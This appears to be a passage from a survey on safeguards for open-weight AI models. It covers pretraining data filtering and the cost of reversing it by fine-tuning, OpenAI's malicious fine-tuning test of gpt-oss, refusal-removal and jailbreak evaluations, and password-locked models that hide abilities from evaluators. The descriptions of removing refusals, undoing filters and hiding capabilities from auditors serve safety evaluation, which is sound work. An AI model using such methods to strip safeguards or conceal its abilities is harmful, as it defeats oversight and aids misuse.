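O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can give the model a search tool can also search without the model, so the model may add little. That is reasonable for a simple question with an obvious source. But Casper and colleagues note that experts find answers on the web more effectively than beginners do, and the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would be worse at finding dangerous information as well as at recalling it. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

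O'Brien and colleagues also tried training the models on false biology. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised scores on the test. A language model had rewritten each document separately, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the errors didn't form a coherent belief. Slocum and colleagues, who successfully implanted false facts, built a consistent story around each one.

Anthropic's own experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained a medium-sized model on the remainder. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss elsewhere. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they measure from the 25% that guessing would score:

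1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

The fall is still less than three percentage points, and the unfiltered model had little harmful knowledge to begin with. The experiment also showed that choosing a filter is hard. One classifier did best on documents written by a language model, but adding it as a second check on real documents produced a model with slightly more harmful knowledge. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would reverse the effect of filtering.

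### Ten thousand steps for fifty dollars

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, worked out the price of 10,000 steps of fine-tuning from the chip time that O'Brien and colleagues reported. One full run took about 10 hours on a single chip, or $50 at $5 an hour. The compute rule gives a similar answer:

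6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million = 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

On the chip assumed earlier, that takes about nine hours and costs $26. Pretraining used about 1,800 times as many tokens.

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because they treat 10,000 steps as enough to recover the lost performance, while O'Brien and colleagues reported that their models still resisted the training up to that point. $50 is the price of the longest attack that anyone tried on these models. If full recovery took ten times as much training, it would still cost $500, and a more skilful attacker might need less.

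Both figures apply only to an attacker who already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues had a ready-made collection of about 24,000 documents on the subject they had filtered out.

### Models of proteins and genomes

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for specialised biology models, which learn from protein or genome sequences much as a language model learns from text. Developers often leave viral sequences out of the training data. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested this safeguard by pretraining protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins.

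Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, especially the larger models, but barely changed their performance on other proteins. One test measured the rank correlation (1 is perfect agreement) between the models' predictions of how mutations affect proteins and laboratory measurements. On viral proteins, the largest model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest without filtering, but only 0.071 higher with it, about a third as much. On other proteins, the difference was about 0.23 with or without filtering.

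The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until they predicted viral proteins as well as the unfiltered models did. The costs below assume $4 per chip-hour, and we converted the figures for the smaller models to dollars ourselves at that rate.

| Parameters | Operations needed to recover (× 10¹⁸) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under 15 cents |
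| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | About $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 |

Larger models improved faster with each step, but they had more to regain, so they also needed more data. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, recovery for a model 100 times larger than the biggest one here would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000. That would strain an individual's budget but not a funded group's. But this is a very long extrapolation, and Maiwald and colleagues mention an experiment on text models that found the opposite trend in the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery.

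They also acknowledge that they trained each model only once and for fewer steps than usual. Longer training would probably have increased the effect of filtering. Their tests measure how well a model predicts biological data, and nobody has established how a change in those scores corresponds to a change in danger.

Earlier studies examined Evo 2, a genome model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. After less than an hour of fine-tuning on one chip, the model predicted the genomes of some excluded viruses about as well as it predicted harmless sequences like those in its original training data. The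 fine-tuning data contained close relatives of those viruses, but not the viruses themselves.

Training helped much less with more distant relatives. In one case, 1,000 steps improved a measure of the model's prediction error by about 20%, and in another, 2,000 steps produced no significant improvement. How well filtering withstands further training may therefore depend on how closely the attacker's data resembles the data that was filtered out.

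Fine-tuning with 29 hours of chip time raised the average correlation for predicting the effects of mutations from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the scores of models trained without such a filter. But Wei and colleagues reached 0.159 without fine-tuning, by training a simple predictor on Evo 2's internal signals. The model had apparently developed some of the ability from the permitted data, though its normal output didn't show it. Filtering out the obvious documents therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will lack the related ability.

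The scores are low in any case. In a later summary in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson say that a correlation of around 0.2 is far too weak for reliable malicious use.

*Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, a 2025 study by James Black and others, also found partial recovery in Evo 2. Fine-tuning on excluded viruses improved its predictions for viruses not in the fine-tuning data. On one task relevant to misuse, the fine-tuned model scored 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody has an unfiltered copy of Evo 2 for comparison, so this kind of study can't show how much of the filter's effect the fine-tuning reversed. They designed their own pairs of models to solve that problem.

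### When the data is the obstacle

A computing cost of a few thousand dollars or less will stop few people who are serious about causing harm, but they still need the missing data and the skill to use it.

Suppose the developer of the cooking assistant had removed every document about desserts before pretraining. To repeat the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, someone would need about 24,000 dessert documents. If a pastry chef spent ten minutes checking each one, the work would take 4,000 hours and cost $200,000 at $50 an hour, 4,000 times the cost of the computing. But dessert recipes are easy to find and mostly reliable, so a cheap classifier could collect them with little checking. If the missing recipes were trade secrets, or if half the published ones were wrong, the attacker's job would be much harder.

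Dangerous subjects probably differ in the same way. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding data out of their estimate because most of the relevant protein data is public, and they warn that this may not hold for other subjects. Researchers could measure how much of an obstacle data is by asking people to restore a model's knowledge of a filtered subject without giving them a dataset.

In the protein study, when the researchers removed only some families of viruses from the data, the models mostly got worse at predicting those families and stayed about as good at the others. A model seems to need data from a family to predict it well, so restricting access to a small amount of sensitive data might have a real effect. But the tests of Evo 2 on close relatives are a reason for caution, since data from similar enough viruses can work as a substitute.

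Skill also matters, because some people who want the knowledge can't fine-tune a model or couldn't tell whether its new answers were right. As with refusals, though, a novice can download a model that someone more skilled has already altered.

### Putting the knowledge where it can be removed

Filtering also keeps knowledge from people with good reasons to have it, such as vaccine researchers. Another approach lets the model learn the dangerous subject but confines the knowledge to a small set of parameters that the developer can delete before release. Maiwald and colleagues cite three papers on such methods, published between 2024 and 2026.

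In a simplified version, each layer of the cooking assistant uses the sum of two matrices, G + R. Training on ordinary text updates G, while training on text about desserts updates only R. The model can answer questions about desserts while R is in place. Removing R should leave a model similar to one that was never trained on text about desserts, provided that the developer labelled the documents correctly and little of the knowledge ended up in G.

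A single pretraining run can produce two models, one for the public and one for vetted users. With filtering, the developer would have to train a second model or teach the missing subject afterwards. But an attacker with the right data could still teach the public model the subject, so deleting R should not make it any harder to retrain than a filtered model.

### Why filter anyway

Data filtering is worth doing for open-weight models even if it costs only $50 to undo, because the alternatives are worse. Unlearning can fail within 16 steps, and users can switch off filters on a model's inputs and outputs. In O'Brien and colleagues' work, data filtering used less than 1% of the training compute, caused no measurable loss in unrelated abilities, and survived harmless fine-tuning. It also helps against people who only write clever prompts, because a prompt can't draw out a fact that the model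 never learned.

Data filtering works best with other safeguards. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model improved its resistance to attacks that put example questions and answers in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that a company hosting a filtered model could turn the model's ability to use supplied text into an advantage by connecting it to a database on the sensitive subject only for trusted users.

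The main argument against filtering is that a thorough filter would also remove useful knowledge. Biology that helps an attacker overlaps with biology that helps a doctor, and Casper and colleagues say it is unresolved whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security. A narrow filter leaves related material from which a capable model might work out what was removed, but a broad filter makes the model less useful to everyone. The *Deep Ignorance* models are too small to establish how this trade-off applies to leading models. Some developers of leading models, including OpenAI with gpt-oss, have reduced the dangerous material in their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published exactly what they removed, how much, or how they checked that the filtering worked.

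## Training for dangerous skills: OpenAI's test on its own open model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to build the most dangerous version of the model that an attacker could make from the weights. Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which reveals little because refusals are so easy to remove. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed the refusals and then trained the model further in biology and hacking, which they call malicious fine-tuning (MFT).

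The researchers wanted to know whether the fine-tuned model would reach "High", a danger level defined in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. A model is High in biology if it could give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The framework also covers AI systems that speed up AI research, but the researchers left that category out because gpt-oss was far from High in it and a little more training was unlikely to change this.

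### The attacker they imagined

The imagined attacker has strong technical skills, software for large-scale reinforcement learning, the means to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of at least $1 million. The attacker cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This is the funded group in the earlier table of actors.

The fine-tuning budget is large compared with the cost of training the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the training run for the larger gpt-oss model, the one the researchers tested, took 2.1 million chip-hours. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, that is $6.3 million, a seven-figure sum like the fine-tuning budget. An attacker who could afford the fine-tuning might therefore be able to afford a training run too, and would be held back mainly by a lack of expertise and the cost of failed attempts.

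The test was harsher in one respect than this description suggests, because the researchers used the same reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, which few outsiders could match. But some actors are more capable than the one the researchers imagined. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the test, gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the weights, a case METR was not asked to consider.

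### Two stages of training

In the first stage, OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning, with a scorer that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to near 0%, and the model kept its scores on general tests. This agrees with the cheaper experiments described earlier, which used a different method.

In the second stage, the researchers trained one version to answer specialist biology questions while using a web browser. They trained another for hacking, using security puzzles in a programming environment with a browser and other tools. OpenAI has not released either version.

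Reinforcement learning suits a model like gpt-oss, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the method can improve a skill without disturbing that reasoning. But reinforcement learning adds few facts, so the biology version would probably have to use the browser to find any fact it needed but hadn't learned in training.

### Biology scores rose but stayed below experts on most tests

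Wallace and colleagues ran four main biology tests. For comparison, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests and three open-weight models from Chinese developers. o3 was one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time, and OpenAI had judged it to be below High.

| Test | Experts' score | Modified gpt-oss compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
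| Long written answers | 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | Below | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding faults in published lab procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding faults in unpublished lab procedures | 36% | Below | Below | Clearly above |

On the questions that required written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused every one, while the modified model beat the experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to ending refusals and using the browser. Much of what the test measured was therefore elicitation, although they also report some increase in ability.

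The one-point lead over o3 is too small to mean much, since the uncertainty on some tests is several points. The paper tested a near-final version of gpt-oss. In the model card, which used the release version, o3 scored highest on that test, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports the gap as 1.2 points. The experts' 80% on the same test is the score for their most common answer to each question. All the models beat 63%, the score an individual expert needed to be in the top fifth.

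The model remained weak at finding faults in lab procedures, even though the researchers noticed this early and added training aimed at it. On the published procedures, every model in the model card, including o3, scored below the median for individual experts, which was 42%.

METR considered this test especially important. OpenAI's o3 was already close to High and had beaten the experts on three of four biology evaluations, falling short only on this one. The judgement that a model is below High could therefore depend heavily on one skill. An outside reviewer suggested dropping the test from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that no other test gave the same information.

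SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, also tested the modified model. The model's average score on four further tests was about the same as o3's and three to five points above that of DeepSeek R1 with a browser. In a wider assessment that included manual testing, SecureBio rated the model below o3 in reliability and depth.

The researchers tried using more computation on each question by having the model answer it many times independently and taking the most common answer, but scores didn't improve. This method corrects random mistakes but not ones that most of the answers share, so the remaining mistakes were probably shared.

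### Half the biology data

OpenAI had also limited what gpt-oss could learn about biology. It removed hazardous material from the pretraining data with a filter built for GPT-4o, and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half.

To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced this way. They used the same training to stop both models from refusing requests. If the halving had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse on the biology tests, but the two models scored about the same.

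The researchers conclude that reducing the data didn't bring an easy gain in safety, and that an attacker may not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text. The second conclusion is weaker, because the comparison only halved the text and left the rest in place. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, each doubling of the training text added about the same number of points, so halving it should lower the score by only about that amount. An attacker who restored documents that the filter had removed completely might gain more.

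The comparison is also less controlled than the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, because OpenAI's two models could differ in other ways that hide the effect of the data. The result is a reason to doubt that mild reductions have much effect, but it isn't evidence against thorough filtering.

### Hacking scores barely moved

For the hacking version, the researchers used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles that require breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test. The trained model did slightly better on these than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. It still scored below o3, by three percentage points in the model card.

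A harder test required models to complete a series of connected steps in each of five simulated computer networks. Wallace and colleagues expected a human professional to complete all five, but every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. They report some success with hints, while the model card reports none.

Removing refusals and adding a browser had helped most in biology, but they helped little here. The original gpt-oss never refused on these tests, so removing refusals couldn't raise the scores. Even after training with the browser, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

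The model was held back mostly by poor general competence in long tasks rather than by a lack of specialist knowledge. It misjudged time limits, wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, made poor use of hints, and abandoned promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long tasks with tools, so training on a few hundred puzzles in one field was unlikely to fix these problems.

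The researchers also tried supervised training on successful solutions and had the model choose among several possible next actions. Nothing they tried gained more than four percentage points.

They then estimated how far an attacker could get by letting the model retry each puzzle. Their formula for the share of puzzles solved at least once in k tries is

share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on a single try, and α describes how independent the tries are. If α is 1, the tries are fully independent. The closer α is to 0, the more the same mistakes recur across tries.

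If p is 0.2 and α is 1, seven tries would solve 79% of the puzzles. If α is 0.3, it would take 367 tries to solve 73%. These values are only illustrations, but Wallace and colleagues estimate from their own data that gpt-oss would need 367 tries to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. They think a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when working in private, for example when searching published code for flaws. On a live system, where each attempt risks discovery, needing that many would probably deter an attacker.

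### How close this came to the worst case

The researchers list several reasons why a real attacker might do better. Their training data was small and covered only some of the relevant skills, partly because specialists must select such data carefully. They also used simple tools, and earlier studies had found that models perform better on long tasks when one copy can delegate parts of the work to others.

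They also didn't put back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. This may be the most important omission, because many harmful abilities depend on combining knowledge about the world. The computing would have fitted easily within the budget. Gpt-oss uses only about 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token, so the compute rule gives

6 × 5.1 billion × 1 billion tokens ≈ 3.1 × 10¹⁹ operations

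One pass over a billion tokens would therefore cost about $64 on the chip assumed earlier. The attacker could afford it even if the true cost were a hundred times higher. The obstacle would be finding and checking the documents, and OpenAI's researchers may have been better placed to do that than almost anyone else.

These omissions all suggest that the measured scores understate the worst case for gpt-oss. The worst cases for the other open-weight models would also be higher than their scores, because the researchers didn't give those models the same training and ran most of the comparisons without giving them a browser. The claim that gpt-oss added little to what was already available is therefore better supported than the claim that no such attacker could bring it to High.

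Even the first claim relies only on test scores, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that other qualities could matter, such as how easy a model is to run or fine-tune. The larger gpt-oss model can run on a single data-centre chip, so an attacker might prefer it to a rival that scores the same but needs a rack of machines.

### What outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its methods before the release. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. In response, OpenAI added training on finding faults in lab procedures, created a new test from procedures that had never been online, and separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by a lack of ability.

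METR's part of the review was narrow because OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. It made one material edit at OpenAI's request, removing a reference to an earlier draft of the paper, and says its conclusions didn't change.

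METR's main remaining concern was the definition of High. It asked for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore see that the modified model scored below o3 and below experts on most tests, but they can't tell how far it was from High. They have to rely on OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed the results and concluded that the model hadn't reached High.

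### Stronger open models since then

The comparison with other models dates from mid-2025. The 2026 conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* states its conclusion as a belief that the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is "limited". That conclusion depends on which other models were available. Newer open-weight models make it safer for gpt-oss, because an attacker now has better models to choose from, but it is little evidence of how risky those better models are.

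The change is clearest in hacking. The British and American government institutes that test AI models had Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) reports that the model completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for such tasks a month earlier, reached step 11 on average, and the best US models reached step 28.5.

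This was a different network from the five in OpenAI's test, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own once someone has given it a way in. On a separate set of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the most capable models achieved on 20 tasks on average.

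Kimi K3 also seems less prone to the general weaknesses that held gpt-oss back. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes it as substantially more reliable on long tasks than the open-weight models the company had tested before. It kept track of its progress, interpreted tool output correctly and recovered from failed approaches, although it solved none of the problems in Irregular's hardest set.

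An attacker in 2025 would have had to add this general competence, which even OpenAI's researchers couldn't do with a few hundred puzzles, but now the downloaded model already has it. This competence may also make malicious fine-tuning more effective, because reinforcement learning can improve a model that succeeds once in ten attempts but not one that never succeeds. Whether such training would work on Kimi K3 is an open question.

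Open-weight models have also moved closer to closed ones. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in hacking. AISI has since measured a smaller gap, but cautions that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match closed models' more recent jumps.

In biology, the evidence is less precise. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra says her team tested several open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. Removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. Removing safeguards corresponds to the first of OpenAI's two stages, and it may be enough on its own if the model is already very capable.

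The leading closed models have since passed the High level, which o3 stayed below. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family, including the smallest, as High in both biology and hacking. If the best open-weight models are close to these, malicious fine-tuning could plausibly bring one to High. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open-weight models might reach that level if progress continued. But nobody has published a measurement that would settle this, and a model's score on hacking tests doesn't measure its ability in biology.

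### No comparable test since

No developer appears to have published a comparable test of a newer open-weight model. Meta explicitly left malicious fine-tuning out of its safety report on Code World Model, an open-weight model released soon after gpt-oss. Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, but non-experts can use modified models that experts share.

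*Muse Glimmer 30B*, a model card for an open-weight model that Meta released in August 2026, lists safety checks for chemical, biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. The list doesn't show that Meta trained the model to be as harmful as possible before running them.

Tse and colleagues, whose framework the developer Z.AI helped write, say worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning is necessary before an open-weight release. They describe how outside security partners examined Z.AI's GLM-5.3 under controlled conditions before the company published the weights. This let outsiders look for problems while Z.AI could still withhold the model, but it isn't the same as publishing what a maliciously fine-tuned version can do.

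Developers may have run such tests privately. The Combating Terrorism Center points out that developers measure safety against standards they set themselves and have no obligation to publish the results.

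## Testing the modified model

Anyone who has modified a model needs to know what the new version will do and how well it can do it. The easiest test is to count refusals. Better tests involve grading the answers, comparing the model with human experts, or training it further to look for abilities it hasn't shown. Tests for harmful aims are separate because they use ordinary requests.

### Counting refusals

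In a refusal test, evaluators send the model a fixed list of harmful requests and count how many it declines. BioTIER, from SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, is a recent example for biology. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts. A model open to the general public should decline 398 of them. It should answer the other 144, which are harmless, although some are close to dangerous subjects. Without the harmless prompts, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

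Across 52 models, the refusal rate on the dangerous prompts ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. No open-weight model refused even half of them. Most models answered nearly all the harmless prompts.

A hosted model's refusal rate can change without retraining. Over three months, SecureBio saw refusals by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rise by almost 30% after Google added a safeguard outside the model. Two other companies' models began refusing less over the same period. Researchers comparing a hosted model before and after fine-tuning should therefore run both tests close together in time.

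A bigger problem is that a refusal count ignores what the answers contain. Suppose that three versions of the cooking assistant each get 100 requests for desserts (the numbers are invented):

| Version | Refusals | Nonsense | Usable recipes | "Harmful" by refusal count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 0 | 5 | 5% |
| Carefully fine-tuned | 10 | 5 | 85 | 90% |
| Damaged by bad training | 0 | 98 | 2 | 100% |

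The refusal count makes the damaged version look the most dangerous, although it gives the fewest usable recipes.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studied jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. An earlier paper had claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 just from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

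They then had five people rate how well the jailbreak had worked in 1,361 answers, and compared these ratings with those of several automatic scorers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a scorer that searched for refusal phrases rated the answers 0.48 higher on average than the people did. It also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the opposite order, with a rank correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

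The researchers suspected that jailbreaks make models less competent. They tested this by applying 37 jailbreaks to a model that already complied with harmful requests, so that only the quality of its answers could change. They also had GPT-4o answer harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers. Fine-tuning can also make a model less competent, as it did with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, which lost most of its general ability.

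### Grading the answers

StrongREJECT, the test that Souly and colleagues built in response, contains 313 harmful requests. A language model acts as judge. It decides whether each answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. After converting the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A custard recipe with exact quantities but an instruction to boil the eggs for an hour might get 5 for specificity, which converts to 1, and 2 for convincingness, which converts to 0.25. Its score is the average of the two, 0.625. A refusal scores 0, and so does nonsense that gets the lowest rating on both scales. The judge's scores were on average 0.01 higher than the human ratings, and its ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ranking.

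A high score still doesn't mean an answer is correct. The judge rates how convincing the answer is, so a wrong answer can score well if it is fluent and detailed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces the judge's instructions, which also include choosing the higher rating when unsure. This made little difference on average in the comparison with people, but another judge model might follow the instruction more strictly.

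The requests are also fairly easy. Souly and colleagues chose ones that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour, which makes the answers simple to check. A model could therefore score highly without being able to help with anything difficult.

Hossain and colleagues measured harm with StrongREJECT, so they paired it with their 10% limit on lost ability. The general test they used for that limit is a reasonable stand-in for other ability tests. When a model's score on it fell by at least 10%, its scores for following instructions, conversation, maths and coding each also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases.

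The 10% limit is somewhat arbitrary, and raising it to 20% allowed higher harm scores, especially for two of the smaller Qwen models. The general test also used only 560 questions, so a score of 45% has a sampling error of about 2 points, while the 10% limit allows a drop of only 4.5 points. Evaluators can report harm scores at several limits and use more questions when a model falls close to one of those limits.

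### Comparing the model with experts

Harder tests cover knowledge that a person would need to cause serious harm, or practical laboratory problems. The best-known knowledge test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues built for more than $200,000 and described in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Specialists wrote its four-option multiple-choice questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The paper counts 4,157 questions, but *ICCU* (2026) lists 3,668, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

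A public list of dangerous questions would be a hazard, so WMDP's questions cover neighbouring subjects and background knowledge instead. To check whether these can stand in for dangerous questions, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning.

A low WMDP score is more informative than a high one, because a model that lacks the background knowledge probably can't help much, while a model that has it may still be unable to combine it into a working plan. Finding out whether a person could use the model's help requires trials with people.

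ProtocolQA tests whether a model can find errors in published laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues used a version that requires short written answers. The Virology Capabilities Test contains practical problems from virology laboratories, many with images, and the model must select every correct answer.

To build TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI had experts write out procedures that they had used themselves and that were not online. The experts then introduced an error into a step, described what would go wrong, and asked for the cause. They submitted more than 100 procedures, and OpenAI kept 52, with three questions each. Twelve other experts answered one question per procedure to set the baseline.

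| Test | Score for comparison | Where models stood |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 25% by guessing | 70% for an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 |
| ProtocolQA, short answers | 54%, the level of the top fifth of experts | o3 and the modified gpt-oss were below it in August 2025 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22%, the average expert | o3 was probably above it in 2025 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36%, the level of the top fifth of experts | The modified gpt-oss was below it in August 2025 |

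The entry for o3 on the virology test is an inference from two sources. METR reported that o3 beat experts on every biology evaluation except ProtocolQA, and Wallace and colleagues describe the virology test as an update of one that OpenAI normally uses.

WMDP is no longer much use for ranking strong models, because even small ones score well and the questions have been public since 2024. It can still show whether a safeguard has removed knowledge, since the score should then fall towards 25%. The virology test's expert baseline is probably no longer a useful threshold either. In August 2025, models still had room to improve on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, but newer models, some of which OpenAI treats as High in biology, may no longer have any.

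"Better than experts" can also mean different things. On ProtocolQA, the median expert scored 42%, so a model that scored 48% would beat the typical expert but miss the 54% threshold. TroubleshootingBench had only twelve experts, so its threshold depends on the scores of two or three people. A score of 36% on 52 questions has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

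### Fine-tuning as a measuring instrument

A model may fail a test it could pass because the evaluator used the wrong prompt or earlier training hid the ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) investigated when further training brings out such an ability. To do this, they made models whose hidden abilities they knew in advance.

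Researchers trained each model to do its best when a request contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For example, a cooking assistant could write like a pastry chef when a request contains the word "marzipan" and like a beginner when it doesn't. An evaluator who didn't know the password would see only the beginner's writing. The researchers then fine-tuned these password-locked models without the password and measured how much of the ability came back.

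In tasks that required a long answer, such as writing code, one good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries less information than a worked solution. Training on one subject also unlocked others, even when each subject had a different password.

The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. Locked models given examples written by a weaker model often stayed well below their real ability, however many examples they got. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, in which Anthropic used examples from an earlier version of Claude.

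An evaluator who has no good examples to train on but can recognise a right answer can use reinforcement learning instead. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in coding. It worked less well in maths, where the locked model was imitating a very weak model and so rarely produced a right answer to reinforce.

Real hidden abilities may be harder to bring out. In a small experiment, models that had learned the lock from the start of their training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. A developer who wanted to deceive an auditor could also train the model to resist fine-tuning. Failed fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that an ability is missing, though it is better evidence than a failed prompt.

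Fine-tuning can also help estimate what prompts might achieve. A search for harmful prompts gives only a lower bound on the worst a model can do, since a prompt that nobody tried might work better. Che and colleagues compare testing with fine-tuning to designing a building for several times the load it will carry. They attacked 65 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had undergone unlearning, using five kinds of prompt attack and two kinds of hostile fine-tuning on each. On 64 of the 65, the better fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack.

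The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack and kept the details from the researchers who had built the defences. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models, so it usually gives a cautious estimate of how well a prompt attack will work, but not a guaranteed upper bound. The evidence is also narrower than it may seem, because all 65 models came from the same original and most were snapshots from just eight training runs.

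Even so, a company that keeps its weights private could use fine-tuning to estimate what prompts may later elicit from its model. When tampering attacks were included without increasing the number of measurements, the correlation between the predicted and actual success of the worst prompt attack rose from 0.77 to 0.83.

### Revealing or teaching

Fine-tuning can teach a model new knowledge as well as reveal what it already knew, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that the model had the ability all along. An attacker with the weights benefits in both cases. But if the training only revealed knowledge, the safeguard had never removed it, and the attacker may not need to find any dangerous data.

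The clearest test gives the same training to a similar model that never had the knowledge:

knowledge revealed ≈ gain of the tested model − gain of the model that never had it

Suppose unlearning has brought the cooking assistant down to 25% on a dessert quiz, and a little fine-tuning raises it to 65%. A second assistant, pretrained without any documents about desserts, goes from 25% to 30% with the same fine-tuning. About 5 points of the first assistant's 40-point gain then came from learning new material, and the other 35 came from knowledge that unlearning had hidden. This assumes that the two models learn equally fast, so they should otherwise be as alike as possible.

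In *Deep Ignorance*, training the filtered models on encyclopedia text didn't raise their biology scores, so the text evidently taught no relevant biology. A model with circuit breaking recovered its scores after the same training, so it must have known the biology already.

Most evaluators don't have a matching model that never learned the subject, but they can set aside test questions that the training data doesn't answer, as Deeb and Roger did with the years of events. This works only if the facts are independent. If the training data gives the year when Agnes Tull founded Marrowby's clock museum, a question about the century she lived in is no longer a fair test, because the model could infer the answer from that year.

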